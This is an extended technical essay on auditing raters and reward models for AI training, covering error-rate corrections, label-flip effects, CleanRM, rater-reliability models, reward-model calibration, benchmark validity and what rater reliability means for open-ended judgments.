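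Lee and colleagues reduce the uncertainty by choosing the mix of known-answer items. They start with about ten of each kind, roughly estimate the error rates, and collect more of whichever kind contributes more to the variance. For example, if A wins nearly every comparison, the raters' sensitivity matters far more than their specificity, so most of the items should be ones that A got right. A generator suits this approach because the auditor can keep producing tasks until there are enough pairs of the required kind.

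### When the error rates come from different items

The Rogan-Gladen correction also assumes that raters have the same error rates on the target items as on the known-answer items. Given which reply is better, the probability of a mistake must not depend on anything else about the item. If this holds, the correction is unbiased even when the two sets have different mixes of winners, for example if A wins 30% of the generated tasks and 60% of the real ones. Lee and colleagues mean this kind of change when they describe the correction as unbiased under "distribution shift". Their description does not cover changes in the raters' accuracy.

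Suppose the raters' specificity is 0.75 on the generated tasks but only 0.65 on the real comparisons, because A's long replies are more persuasive when there is no sum to check. The correct calculation is then (0.60 + 0.65 − 1) / 0.50 = 50%, so the reported win was a tie. If sensitivity had also fallen by ten points, to 0.75, the answer would be 62.5%. An observed 60% could therefore mean a tie, a narrow win or a fairly comfortable one, and the comparisons alone cannot show which is right.

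Fiedler derives a formula for this bias. If the auditor uses error rates from the wrong items, the corrected rate is off by

[ π × (change in sensitivity) − (1 − π) × (change in specificity) ] / J

where each change is the true rate on the target items minus the rate that the auditor used, and J comes from the rates that the auditor used. In the first case above, this is (0 + 0.5 × 0.10) / 0.60, or the eight points that separated 58% from 50%. An auditor who can't measure error rates on the target items can at least repeat the calculation for a range of plausible changes and report how far the answer moves.

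Fiedler tested the assumption with AI judges. Two language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. A judge model then read each model's reasoning, without the final answer, and decided whether it led to the correct option. To collect fewer labels, a company might measure the judge's error rates on the model it already uses and apply them to a new one. Fiedler imitated this by measuring the judge's error rates on Qwen's answers and using them for both models.

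On the biology questions, Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's, but the raw scores from Mistral Large as the judge put Gemma 12.7 points behind. The correction widened that gap to 33 points, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points. The judge had accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's, so the error rates measured on Qwen's answers were badly wrong for Gemma's.

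The correction could not have repaired the sign. When both models share the same error rates, the specificity terms cancel in the comparison, leaving

corrected difference = raw difference / J

When J is positive, this formula enlarges a difference but never reverses it. Here J was about 0.38, so the formula multiplied a mistaken lead by about 2.6. A company would have the same problem if it measured its raters' errors on one pair of systems and reused those measurements for another pair.

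Measuring the error rates separately for each model avoided the confident mistake. But J for Gemma's biology answers was only 0.09, so the interval for the difference was too wide to be useful, running from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. A shared correction can also be wrong when J is similar for both models. On the mathematics questions, the models were almost equally accurate, and the 95% interval for the difference between their J values included zero, yet the shared correction put Gemma nine points behind, with an interval that excluded a tie. On the law questions, the raw scores gave the right difference only by luck, because the Mistral judge rated both models about 39 points too high and these errors nearly cancelled.

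Fiedler recommends reporting each model's J, and the difference between the J values, before relying on a corrected comparison. Poor values are a warning sign, but good values do not prove that the correction is safe. The study used only AI judges, though the algebra is the same for human raters.

The best performer in Fiedler's tests was a different method, PPI++ (a form of prediction-powered inference). It starts with the true results on a small labelled sample and adjusts them using the judge's scores on everything else:

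estimate = true rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate on all other items − judge's rate in the sample)

The weight λ falls towards zero as the judge gets worse, so a poor judge does little harm. On biology, PPI++ put Gemma ahead, although by 15 points instead of five. But PPI++ needs true answers for a sample of the target items themselves, which an auditor of open-ended judgments does not have, and generated tasks can't replace that sample. If the labelled sample were scheduling puzzles, the first term would be A's win rate on those puzzles. With weak raters, λ would be near zero, and the method would report almost exactly that rate as A's win rate on everything else.

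### What random flips do to a reward model

A company that uses ratings for training needs more than a corrected percentage, since it feeds each label into the reward model separately. The simplest description of rater error in training is a flip: the rater forms a preference as the Bradley-Terry model predicts, and then, with probability ε, the opposite choice ends up in the data. If s is the true probability that raters prefer reply 1, the recorded probability is

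(1 − ε)s + ε(1 − s) = ε + (1 − 2ε)s

If 15% of labels are flipped, a response that is truly preferred 95% of the time appears to be preferred 0.15 + 0.7 × 0.95, or 81.5%, of the time. The reward model learns differences in reward, which in the Bradley-Terry model equal the log-odds of the preference rate s, ln(s / (1 − s)). This difference is 2.94 at the true rate but only 1.48 at the observed rate.

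| True preference | True difference in reward | Recorded preference with 15% flips | Apparent difference in reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 57% | 0.28 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 71% | 0.90 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 81.5% | 1.48 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 84.3% | 1.68 |

The better reply stays ahead in every row, but flips shrink strong preferences more than weak ones. A reply that nearly everyone would reject looks only a little worse than one that most people would reject. No recorded preference can exceed 85%.

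This compression also makes the data inconsistent. Suppose reply X is truly 1.5 ahead of Y, and Y is 1.5 ahead of Z, so X is 3 ahead of Z. After 15% of the labels are flipped, the two smaller differences each appear to be about 0.96, for a total of 1.91, but the difference between X and Z appears to be 1.50. No set of rewards fits all three differences, so the reward model can only approximate them.

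Since flips that are equally likely in either direction preserve the order of each pair, a reward model should still rank replies fairly well after a moderate number of them. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report a result consistent with this in *Beyond Binary Preferences*. They replaced some of the labels in HelpSteer2, an Nvidia dataset in which raters marked preferences on a seven-level scale from "significantly worse" to "significantly better", with random ones. They then trained reward models on the altered data and tested them on RewardBench, which checks whether a reward model scores the better reply higher. With 25% of the labels replaced, a model performed as well as one trained on the original data, and meaningful learning continued up to 50%.

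These percentages are higher than the share of preferences actually reversed. Three of the seven levels favour each reply and one is a tie, so a random label reverses a recorded preference only three times in seven. Replacing 25% of the labels therefore reverses about 11% of the preferences. The researchers also used their own training method, which accounts for the strength of each preference, so the result may not hold for ordinary Bradley-Terry training.

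Another test moved labels by one level. Even when every label was moved, the average RewardBench score stayed between 0.808 and 0.846, compared with 0.843 for the original data. This suggests that raters who are a little too harsh or generous do little harm. But moving a label by one level can turn a slight preference into a tie, not reverse it. Neither test covers mistakes that raters share, such as choosing the longer reply, which produce wrong labels that reinforce one another.

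### Correcting the loss

Reward-model training uses a penalty, called the loss, that is larger when the model gave the label a lower probability. Let ℓ₁ be the loss when reply 1 is labeled the winner, and ℓ₀ the loss when reply 2 is. If some labels are flipped, the loss can penalize the model for correct predictions. A corrected loss replaces ℓ₁ and ℓ₀ with L₁ and L₀, chosen so that the average corrected loss over possible flips equals the original loss on the true label.

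If raters truly preferred reply 1, the label is right with probability 1 − ε and wrong with probability ε. The reverse holds if they truly preferred reply 2. This gives two equations:

(1 − ε)L₁ + εL₀ = ℓ₁

εL₁ + (1 − ε)L₀ = ℓ₀

To solve for L₁, multiply the first equation by 1 − ε and the second by ε, and subtract. L₀ disappears, leaving

L₁ = [ (1 − ε)ℓ₁ − εℓ₀ ] / (1 − 2ε)

L₀ has the same formula with ℓ₁ and ℓ₀ swapped. With 15% flips, the weights are 0.85/0.7 = 1.214 and −0.15/0.7 = −0.214. Training therefore multiplies the loss for the recorded label by 1.214 and subtracts 0.214 times the loss for the opposite label to offset the flips.

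The half-trained reward model in the board-game example gave the reply with new ideas a probability of 0.73. Its ordinary loss is −ln 0.73, about 0.313, if the label favours that reply, and −ln 0.27, about 1.313, if the label favours the board games. The corrected losses are 0.099 and 1.528, respectively. If raters truly preferred the new ideas, the average corrected loss is 0.85 × 0.099 + 0.15 × 1.528, or about 0.313, which matches the ordinary loss for a label favouring the new ideas.

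When the two kinds of error have different rates, the same steps give

L₁ = [ specificity × ℓ₁ − (1 − sensitivity) × ℓ₀ ] / J

so a small J causes trouble in training as well. With 40% flips, J is 0.2 and the weights become 3 and −2. The correct loss is then a small difference between two large numbers, and each label has a large and mostly random effect. The negative weight brings a further risk. The corrected loss on a single label has no lower limit, so a reward model large enough to memorise labels can keep reducing it by making the difference in reward ever larger.

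Underestimating the flip rate is safer than overestimating it. Suppose the true preference for one response is 95%. If raters flip 30% of the real comparisons but only 15% of the generated ones, training with the 15% rate will recover a preference of 76%, which is too weak but still favors the right response. If they instead flip 15% of the real comparisons and 30% of the generated ones, the recorded preference is 81.5%. Correcting that for 30% flips implies an impossible preference of 129%, and training keeps widening the gap between the two responses' rewards. Generated tasks that are harder than the real work can therefore do more damage than tasks that are too easy.

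### Error rates that differ from item to item

A single flip rate describes preference data poorly because some comparisons are much easier than others. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two pairs of replies. In the first pair, the user wants to move an appointment to 10 a.m. and one reply changes the time to 2 p.m., which almost any rater will spot. In the second, one reply offers practical help and the other offers sympathy, and raters may well differ.

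Suppose raters flip 2% of their preferences in easy comparisons about punctuality and 28% in hard comparisons about tact, for an average of 15%. If the true preference is 80% in both, the true difference in reward is 1.39 in both. Correcting both for 15% flips gives a difference of 2.33 for punctuality and 0.79 for tact. The reward model would learn that punctuality matters much more than tact, even though raters cared about them equally.

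Error rates also seem to vary widely between datasets. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, used a program called Cleanlab to flag suspicious labels in five datasets. It flagged 1.4% of PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.6% of HelpSteer, 6.1% of UltraFeedback, 39% of Anthropic's HH-RLHF and 48% of SHP. Nobody confirmed that the flagged labels were errors. Yeh and colleagues' check had cast doubt on fewer of Anthropic's labels, about 26%.

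CleanRM tries to estimate separate error rates for each item with the help of a small set of items whose labels are correct. It works on single replies marked good or bad, like a thumbs-up button, and not on comparisons. Training takes five steps:

1. A small neural network reads a language model's internal representation of each prompt and reply. It predicts two error rates for that item: μ, the chance that a good reply is marked bad, and ν, the chance that a bad reply is marked good.
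2. A formula converts each recorded label r, which is 1 for good and 0 for bad, into an estimate of the true label: (r − ν) / (1 − μ − ν). This is the Rogan-Gladen correction for a single item. If both error rates are 15%, a "good" becomes 1.214 and a "bad" becomes −0.214. Such values mean little individually, but they average out correctly.
3. The method compares these estimates with the clean set using optimal transport, a way to measure the lowest total cost of turning one collection into another. Matching two items is cheap if their labels agree and the texts have similar meanings.
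4. Training adjusts the small network to reduce that cost, which should move the predicted error rates towards the true ones.
5. The reward model then trains on all the noisy labels with the corrected loss, using each item's own error rates.

The researchers tested this on HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF. They treated the original labels as correct, set 5% aside as the clean set, and added artificial errors to the rest at rates that varied from item to item. The table gives R² on labels without added errors. A perfect reward model scores 1, one that always predicts the average scores 0, and a model that does worse than that scores below 0.

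| Training method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| Corrected loss with one global error rate | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
| TrainRef, the best competing method | 0.291 | 0.470 | 0.771 |
| CleanRM | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

A single global rate helped, but separate rates helped much more, especially on HelpSteer. CleanRM also had the lowest average squared error on all three datasets, although several competing methods had a lower average absolute error. The researchers then trained two language models with the reward models from PKU-SafeRLHF. On HarmBench, a set of prompts designed to provoke harmful replies, an AI model judged one language model's replies safe 79% of the time with CleanRM, compared with 75% with TrainRef and 67% without any correction.

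The uncorrected result on HelpSteer looks far worse than anything Afsharrad and colleagues found at 25% random labels. The different measures may explain part of the gap, because RewardBench depends only on which reply scores higher, while R² also falls when errors compress the scores. The two experiments also involved different kinds of error, so they do not give a common estimate of how much damage a given error rate does.

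Both the artificial errors and the clean set favour CleanRM in a way that an audit with generated tasks would not. The clean items came from the same dataset as the noisy ones, and the proof that the method finds the right error rates assumes that each noisy item has clean items with nearly the same meaning, including both good and bad replies. If the clean items were generated scheduling puzzles, a reply to someone who is grieving would have no close match among them. The transport step would still match it to some of the puzzles, and the resulting error rates could be arbitrary.

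If half the generated replies are flawed but only a fifth of the real ones are, the matching may also treat that difference as rater error and correct mistakes that nobody made. The Rogan-Gladen formula avoids this problem because it uses only the raters' error rates on the generated tasks. CleanRM doesn't use raters' answers to the clean items, so it would leave out the most useful result of the audit.

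Real replies with a planted error, made the way CrowdFlower altered business records, would be a more suitable clean set. They would resemble the target items, and the auditor could match the real share of flaws. But the set would cover only flaws a program can plant, such as a wrong date or total. It would also need many replies, since 5% of HelpSteer's roughly 37,000 is about 1,850. CleanRM's developers also leave extending it to comparisons, the usual form of AI feedback, for future work.

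SelectiveRM, from the paper that reported the Cleanlab figures, needs no clean set. It also matches items by meaning and label, but it leaves a fraction of the labels unmatched and drops those that conflict most with similar items. In the CleanRM experiments, it came close to TrainRef, with an R² of 0.286 on HelpSteer. Like agreement-based filters, it may discard honest minority views.

### Learning rewards and rater reliability together

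CleanRM gives each item its own error rates and ignores who labelled it. Shejole and colleagues do the reverse, giving each rater a single reliability, β, and estimating it together with the rewards. The probability that a rater prefers reply 1 is

1 / (1 + e^−β(r₁ − r₂))

where β is 1 for an ideal rater, 0 for someone guessing at random and −1 for someone who reverses every preference. Like the Dawid-Skene method, the algorithm goes back and forth between two sets of estimates, here the raters' reliabilities and the rewards.

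Crowd-BT, a method from 2013, uses flips instead. It defines a rater's reliability as the probability that they don't flip, and takes the starting value from known-answer items, so a rater who gets 85% of them right begins at 0.85. The two models differ most on obvious pairs. If the difference in reward is 5, a rater who flips 15% of the time is wrong about 15% of the time, while one with a β of 0.5 is wrong 8% of the time. The β model seems more realistic for someone who is a little careless, and the flip model for someone who sometimes clicks without looking.

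Shejole and colleagues tested their method on two crowdsourced datasets with known answers. In the larger one, 4,091 people made about 250,000 judgments about which of two faces was older. The method put 79.21% of pairs in the right order, compared with 79.01% for an ordinary Bradley-Terry model that gave everyone's judgments equal weight. In the smaller one, about the difficulty of reading passages, the method got 69.59% right and the ordinary model 68.04%, while Crowd-BT did slightly better than both, at 70.02%.

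The gain on faces was probably tiny because the dataset's creators had already removed people who failed on pairs with a large age gap, which served as known-answer items, so few unreliable raters were left to find. When the researchers added artificial spammers, up to 44% of all raters, the ordinary model got much worse, while the methods that estimate rater reliability worsened far less. A company that has already screened its raters with an easy test may therefore gain little from estimating their reliability.

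The method is also further from being usable in AI training than its description suggests. It calculates a score for each item in a fixed list, and each face appeared in about 55 comparisons on average. A language model's reply may appear in only one comparison, and a reward model must also score replies that no rater has seen. Shejole and colleagues leave the method's use with reward models for future work. In simulations, all the methods performed worse when each rater made fewer comparisons.

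Known answers could help determine whether the majority of raters is right, which more comparisons alone cannot do. The formula gives exactly the same probabilities if every reward and every reliability changes sign, so the raters' choices fit both possibilities equally well. Assuming that most raters are honest settles the question in practice, but it doesn't remove bias that the raters share, and the same is true in the Dawid-Skene method.

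If most raters favour longer replies, generated tasks in which the longer reply is often wrong would give some credit to the raters who don't. Generated tasks are better suited to this use than to serving as CleanRM's clean set, because here they need not resemble the target items in meaning. But a rater's reliability has to carry over from the generated tasks to the target items, which is a strong assumption when each rater has a single reliability score. A lawyer who is bad at timetables would start with little influence on contract questions too. If the scores on generated tasks only set the starting values, as in Crowd-BT, the lawyer's other answers can correct this. An auditor can also run the method with and without the generated tasks and look closely at the raters whose reliability changes most.

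## Testing the reward model on generated tasks

A company can give the raters' test items to the reward model it trained on their labels. A reward model can score thousands of pairs quickly, so an auditor can measure its errors much more precisely than a single rater's. The test has four steps:

1. The reward model scores both replies to a generated task. Suppose it gives the correct running order for the talks a reward of 3.1 and the flawed one 1.9.
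2. The auditor puts the gap of 1.2 into the Bradley-Terry formula, which gives the higher-scoring reply a probability of 77%. This step needs both replies because a single reward has no meaning as a probability, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains.
3. The auditor sorts the pairs into groups by this probability.
4. For each group, the auditor compares the average probability with the share of pairs in which the higher-scoring reply is correct according to the answer key.

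Here is an invented result for 1,000 pairs:

| Probability of the higher-scoring reply | Pairs | Average probability | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 100 | 55% | 53% | 2 points |
| 60–70% | 150 | 65% | 60% | 5 points |
| 70–80% | 200 | 75% | 68% | 7 points |
| 80–90% | 250 | 85% | 76% | 9 points |
| 90–100% | 300 | 96% | 86% | 10 points |

The reward model is right on 727 pairs, or 72.7%, but it is overconfident in every group. Expected calibration error (ECE) summarises this by averaging the gaps, with each group weighted by its share of the pairs:

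ECE = 0.10 × 2 + 0.15 × 5 + 0.20 × 7 + 0.25 × 9 + 0.30 × 10 = 7.6 points

Even a perfectly calibrated model would have an expected calibration error (ECE) of about two percentage points when measured on 1,000 pairs, because random variation in either direction counts as error.

A low ECE does not make a reward model useful. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) notes that a model can reach an ECE of zero by giving every item the same probability, equal to its average accuracy. If a reward model gave every higher-scoring reply a probability of 72.7% and was right 72.7% of the time, its ECE would be zero, but its probabilities would not separate easy pairs from hard ones. The Brier score penalises this. It is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if correct, 0 if not), so lower is better. The uniform model scores 0.198 and the overconfident one about 0.193.

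### Calibrated to the raters or to the truth

Suppose raters make random mistakes on 15% of items, including items where one reply is clearly correct. A reward model that has learned their behaviour perfectly will give the correct reply 85% on a clear item, because that is how often raters choose it. A reward model that is faithful to the truth should give it nearly 100%. Both models rank every clear pair correctly, but their calibration errors depend on the standard:

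| Probability given to the correct reply | ECE against the answer key | ECE against raters' choices |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 15 points | 0 points |
| 99% | 1 point | 14 points |

An auditor who reports only "an ECE of 15 points" could therefore be describing a reward model that learned exactly what it was trained to learn. If the company used a corrected training loss to offset raters' mistakes, the 85% should move towards 100%, so the auditor can also use the first column to check whether the correction worked. On open-ended judgments, the auditor can measure calibration only against people's choices.

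Published studies have used both standards. *RewardUQ* (2026) computes expected calibration error (ECE) for predicted preferences, while *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) uses labels verified by GPT-4o and people. The latter reports an ECE on RewardBench of 26.7% for a baseline model and 10.6% and 5.2% for two versions of its own method.

Developers can also adjust the probabilities after training. *WildReward* (2026) multiplies each reward gap by one fitted number and adds another before applying the logistic function. It fits the two numbers on half of a benchmark and reports an ECE of 2.76% on the other half. In the example above, multiplying every gap by 2.65 would raise 85% to 99% without changing which reply scores higher. But it would also raise a doubtful 60% to 75%. Numbers fitted on scheduling puzzles may also be wrong for advice about grief.

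### Locating a fault

Giving raters and the reward model the same items can show where a problem began. If raters get 92% right and the reward model only 70%, the raters could usually see the errors, so the fault probably lies in training. The model may be too small, or its training data may contain nothing like these tasks. To find out which, the auditor can test how well the reward model predicts raters' choices on ordinary comparisons held out of training. If it predicts them well, the more likely explanation is that its training data lacked this kind of task.

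If the raters and the reward model both score 70%, the labels are the likelier source of the model's errors, especially if both miss the same items. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be wrong on about 9% of items (0.3 × 0.3). An overlap of 25% would suggest that the model has learned the raters' mistakes, though the auditor should compare items of equal difficulty, since both can get hard ones wrong. Random mistakes partly cancel out, so raters who are right 70% of the time can produce a reward model that is right 92% of the time.

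The auditor can use a generator to narrow the search further, for example by making the flawed reply longer in half the pairs and shorter in the other half. If raters and the reward model both do much worse when the flawed reply is longer, the model has probably learned from the labels to favour longer replies.

### Whether accuracy predicts the quality of trained models

A reward model that scores well on checkable items may still train a poor language model. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, say a measurement has predictive validity if it predicts relevant outcomes. For a reward model, the most important outcome is the quality of the language model it helps to train.

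In an early test of this, Frick, Li and colleagues (*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, 2024) had nine reward models choose between replies to 8,000 prompts, then trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B on each model's choices. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. The copies then competed on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare replies from two unnamed models. After 12,190 votes, four of the nine copies scored slightly below the original Llama, but the differences were within the margin of error.

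The researchers compared these results with two sets of tests, released together as Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE). One measures agreement with 16,038 earlier votes by Arena users. The other measures how often a reward model prefers a correct answer to an incorrect one. Agreement with votes was the better predictor of success on the Arena, but it may have had an advantage because votes also determined the Arena results. Consistent with this, when the researchers adjusted those results for style, the correlations for agreement with votes fell slightly, while those for correctness did not change.

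Among the checkable subjects, mathematics predicted the results best. In the published scores, the correlation is about 0.75 for mathematics, 0.4 for code and 0.16 for following precise instructions, the subject closest to scheduling talks under four conditions. For average correctness across all five subjects, the correlation is 0.60, but with only nine reward models, its 95% interval runs from about −0.1 to 0.9. Frick and colleagues also caution that they tested only one language model and one training method.

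*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) found a much closer relationship when reward models only had to select replies. In most of the benchmark's six domains, which include factuality, mathematics and safety, a reward model has to pick the correct reply out of four. The researchers then had a language model write 16 replies to each prompt in a separate set and kept the reply that the reward model scored highest. Across 113 reward models, benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the selected replies. Factuality scores were the most predictive overall, and mathematics scores were especially informative about mathematics and code. *RM-Bench* (2024) also found that higher-scoring reward models selected better answers in those two subjects.

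Most of the tasks in this test also had checkable answers, so the 0.87 mainly shows that a reward model that is good at spotting correct answers on one set of problems is good at it on others. It is much weaker evidence of how well a reward model judges poems or personal advice.

The relationship mostly did not hold when Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models for training. They used each one to train the same language model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The language model averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before this training.

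| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | PPE correctness | PPE agreement with votes | Trained model's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine from the Tulu family, trained on similar prompts | 49.8–68.7 | 57.5–61.6 | 59.5–63.5 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Two from the Tulu family, trained on different prompts | 65.6–66.7 | 59.3–59.5 | 61.0–61.1 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Three from another family | 69.4–72.9 | 63.7–64.6 | 63.2–63.5 | 54.5–56.4 |
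| Three deliberately trained on reversed preferences | 6.1–42.0 | 40.0–54.5 | 36.2–62.2 | 38.0–56.4 |

The three reward models with the highest scores on both correctness benchmarks barely improved the language model. They also agreed with Arena votes about as often as the best of the others, so a preference benchmark would not have shown the problem. Among the nine reward models in the first row, a higher score brought no clear benefit. A very low score was more informative, since the two worst reward models left the language model no better or much worse than before. So an auditor can use a benchmark to reject a bad reward model, but not to choose the best of several decent ones.

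### Matters of taste

Correctness scores can also exaggerate the differences between reward models on subjective tasks. *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (2025) tested seven reward models that ranged from 59% to 84% on RewardBench 2. On everyday tasks where people's preferences differ, all seven scored between 60% and 69%. In *Beyond Correctness* (2025), conventional reward models scored 52.7%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, on pairs of creative and persuasive texts chosen so that grammar, factual errors and length didn't reveal which one people preferred.

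A benchmark built from preferences does not necessarily predict training results either. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of generally good replies in which only one meets a particular user's wishes. Its ranking of six reward models correlated at 0.26 with how well they selected replies and at 0.37 with how well they trained a language model. For two older preference benchmarks, the correlations were between 0.03 and 0.14. With six reward models, a rank correlation must reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant, so these results are weak support for Ma and colleagues' description of their benchmark as a "faithful predictor". They also used a very small language model and had an AI judge rate its replies.

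In creative writing, a more accurate reward model can train a worse language model. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compared reward models that reason in writing before choosing a story with others that choose immediately. A larger AI judge provided the correct answers. The reasoning models matched the judge's choices more often at every size tested, but in seven of eight comparisons, the language models trained with the immediate ones achieved higher ratings from the same judge. In one comparison, the language model trained with a reasoning model peaked at 803 on a chess-style rating scale and then fell to 501, while the one trained with an immediate model peaked at 961.

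This result depends heavily on the larger judge, which was trained on Reddit votes and agreed with 79% of them on new pairs of human-written stories. The judge also chose without reasoning and had the same kind of training as the immediate models, so it may have favoured them. A limited follow-up with a different AI judge was inconclusive. The study still shows that a reward model's agreement with a judge on a fixed set of stories does not guarantee good training results by that judge's standards.

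### Why accurate reward models can train poorly

Accuracy counts every mistake equally, although some mistakes affect training more than others. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, used 13 reward models to train each of four language models. The correlation between ranking accuracy and the resulting improvement was below 0.4, and negative for some language models. This was true even when they measured accuracy on the prompts used in training. Scores on RewardBench 2 were much less predictive.

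Shang and colleagues explain that training mainly reinforces replies that score above the language model's current average. If a reward model misorders two bad replies but scores both below that average, the mistake usually does little harm. Misjudging a reply that the language model almost never writes also matters little. Some mistakes even help, because too low a score for a common but mediocre reply can keep the language model from settling on it before it learns to write a better one. A measure that ignored errors among low-scoring replies usually predicted improvement better, though still weakly. The study treated another reward model's scores as correct, so its figures do not directly show how people would rate the results.

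A reward model can also choose the right reply for a bad reason. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two reward models that explain their choices. Their accuracy differed by less than one percentage point on each of three benchmarks, but a language model trained with the first, Qwen3-14B, kept improving, while one trained with the second, RRM-32B, collapsed. An AI judge found that when RRM-32B chose correctly, its explanation missed the real reason in 37–62% of cases, depending on the benchmark, compared with 20–40% for Qwen3-14B. For example, when someone's presentation has gone badly, a reward model might correctly choose the sympathetic reply, but because it uses bullet points. A language model trained on such choices could learn to add bullet points instead of sympathy. But two reward models are too few to establish that bad reasons caused the collapse.

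Generated tasks make both problems easier to investigate. The generator records which condition each flawed reply breaks, so an auditor can check whether a reward model's explanation names that condition. The auditor can also test both the reward model and the raters on wrong answers that the current language model gives to these tasks.

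## The argument from correct answers to reliable judgments

Generated tasks can show how often a rater or a reward model picks the correct timetable, but companies mostly need raters for open-ended questions, such as which of two replies gives better advice. An auditor who uses timetable scores to decide whose advice ratings to trust has to assume that raters who do well on known-answer tasks also judge open-ended questions reliably. To test that assumption, the auditor has to define "reliable" for questions that have no correct answer.

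Four invented raters help to compare the possible meanings:

- Ingrid is careful but has unusual values. She thinks good advice is blunt, even for someone in distress.
- Marcus is good at logic, but replies that flatter the user sway him more than he realises.
- Ruth is a doctor who rates medical replies expertly in the morning and poorly at the end of a long shift.
- Tomas reads everything closely but has no settled view on many of the questions.

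### What reliability can mean without a correct answer

Suppose a user asks whether to lend $2,000 to a brother who never repaid the last loan. One reply advises refusing, and the other suggests lending half.

Asking raters to repeat a comparison a week later is an imperfect test of their reliability. A rater who always picks the longer reply would pass, and a careful rater who finds the two replies about equally good could change their choice without making a mistake. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same reply 68% of the time. The figure was 74% where they had originally called one reply much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better. Close calls therefore explain some of the changes, but about a quarter of the strong preferences also vanished or reversed.

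Agreement with other raters is no better as a definition of reliability. By that definition, Ingrid is unreliable because most people prefer gentler advice, and raters who share a bias are all reliable. A rater can also be consistent and still disagree with everyone else. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated the similarity of two AI replies on a five-point scale. When they saw a pair again after a long delay, their new rating was never more than one point from the old one. But agreement between raters was only 0.61 for similarity of form and 0.33 for similarity of meaning, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

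A third possibility is to compare a rater's answer with their own considered view, meaning what they would choose after reading slowly and hearing the main arguments. This is fairer to Ingrid, whose considered view is also blunt. But a rater prejudiced against a dialect may mark down replies written in it, stand by that after any amount of thought, and so pass. Tomas fails however hard he works, because he has no considered view about the loan.

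It is also hard to find out what someone's considered view is, and asking for reasons may not help. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people choose between pairs of replies from Anthropic's dataset and explain some of their choices. Four times per person, the explanation page secretly presented the reply they had rejected as the one they had chosen. They failed to point out the switch 91% of the time. One person, who had chosen a sound explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, was shown a reply describing Lucifer as a planet and praised it for "specific and accurate information".

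The experiment shows that a fluent explanation is weak evidence of a settled preference. It does not show that the original choices were arbitrary. Some people may have trusted the page over their memory, and 40% either pointed out at least one switch or described the trick when asked afterwards.

The last candidate is sensitivity to relevant changes but not to irrelevant ones. If the user adds that the brother has just lost his job, a reliable rater might reasonably prefer the other reply, but swapping the replies' positions on the screen should make no difference. A program can generate such variations in bulk, so this is the easiest of the four tests to automate.

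A bad rater can pass this test too. Someone who always prefers the advice that will hurt the brother most may follow the facts perfectly. Psychologists have a related measure for experts, the Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index, which divides how much a person's ratings differ between cases by how much they differ when the same case comes up again. Pauley, O'Hare and Wiggins used it in *Measuring expertise in weather-related aeronautical risk perception* to compare qualified pilots, student pilots and geography students, who all rated the risk of flying in various weather conditions. The three groups' scores did not differ significantly, so people without expertise can evidently rate consistently and distinguish between cases.

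A good rater may fail an audit if the auditor has a different idea of what is relevant. Ghafouri and colleagues compared ratings of two requests they considered equivalent, both for help with sabotaging a nuclear reactor. One person gave the first request a harm rating of 100 out of 100 and the second a 0, which is hard to defend. But the average rating was also 15 points higher for the first request, which included the words "ignoring alarms". Either the wording swayed many people in the same direction, or they saw a real difference that the researchers did not.

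The most useful definition for the argument about known-answer items combines the last two ideas. A judgment is unreliable if the rater would withdraw it after careful thought, or if it depends on something the rater agrees is irrelevant. By this definition, Ingrid is reliable. Marcus is unreliable whenever he would be embarrassed to learn that flattery had decided his choice, and Ruth is unreliable in the evening. Tomas is unreliable on questions where he has no view, because a little more thought could lead him to either answer. The definition doesn't cover whether a rater's values are good, which the company has to decide separately.

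### The argument in four premises

The case for trusting raters who pass can be set out like this:

1. Scores on generated items measure lasting traits, such as attention, comprehension and skill.
2. Weaknesses in the same traits cause much of the error in open-ended judgments.
3. Raters behave the same way on both kinds of task.
4. Whatever differences remain among the raters who pass are either legitimate disagreements or small errors.

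If all four are true, a rater with a high score will make few serious errors on open-ended work.

The idea is much older than AI feedback. In a 1757 essay on taste, which appears in *Readings in the History of Æsthetics*, the philosopher David Hume retells a story about two men asked to judge a cask of wine. Both call it good, but one notices a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. People ridicule them until someone empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather thong at the bottom. The key works like a known-answer item. It proves that both men had sensitive palates, but not that the wine was good, which is what they had been asked to judge.

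### Lasting traits and temporary states

Attention and comprehension are plausibly lasting traits. Someone who reads instructions to the end this week will probably do so next week, and *A Glimpse Far into the Future* found that people's accuracy on small online tasks stayed steady within one type of task. A task generator strengthens the case because the auditor can test each rater on many days and average the scores to reduce the effect of luck.

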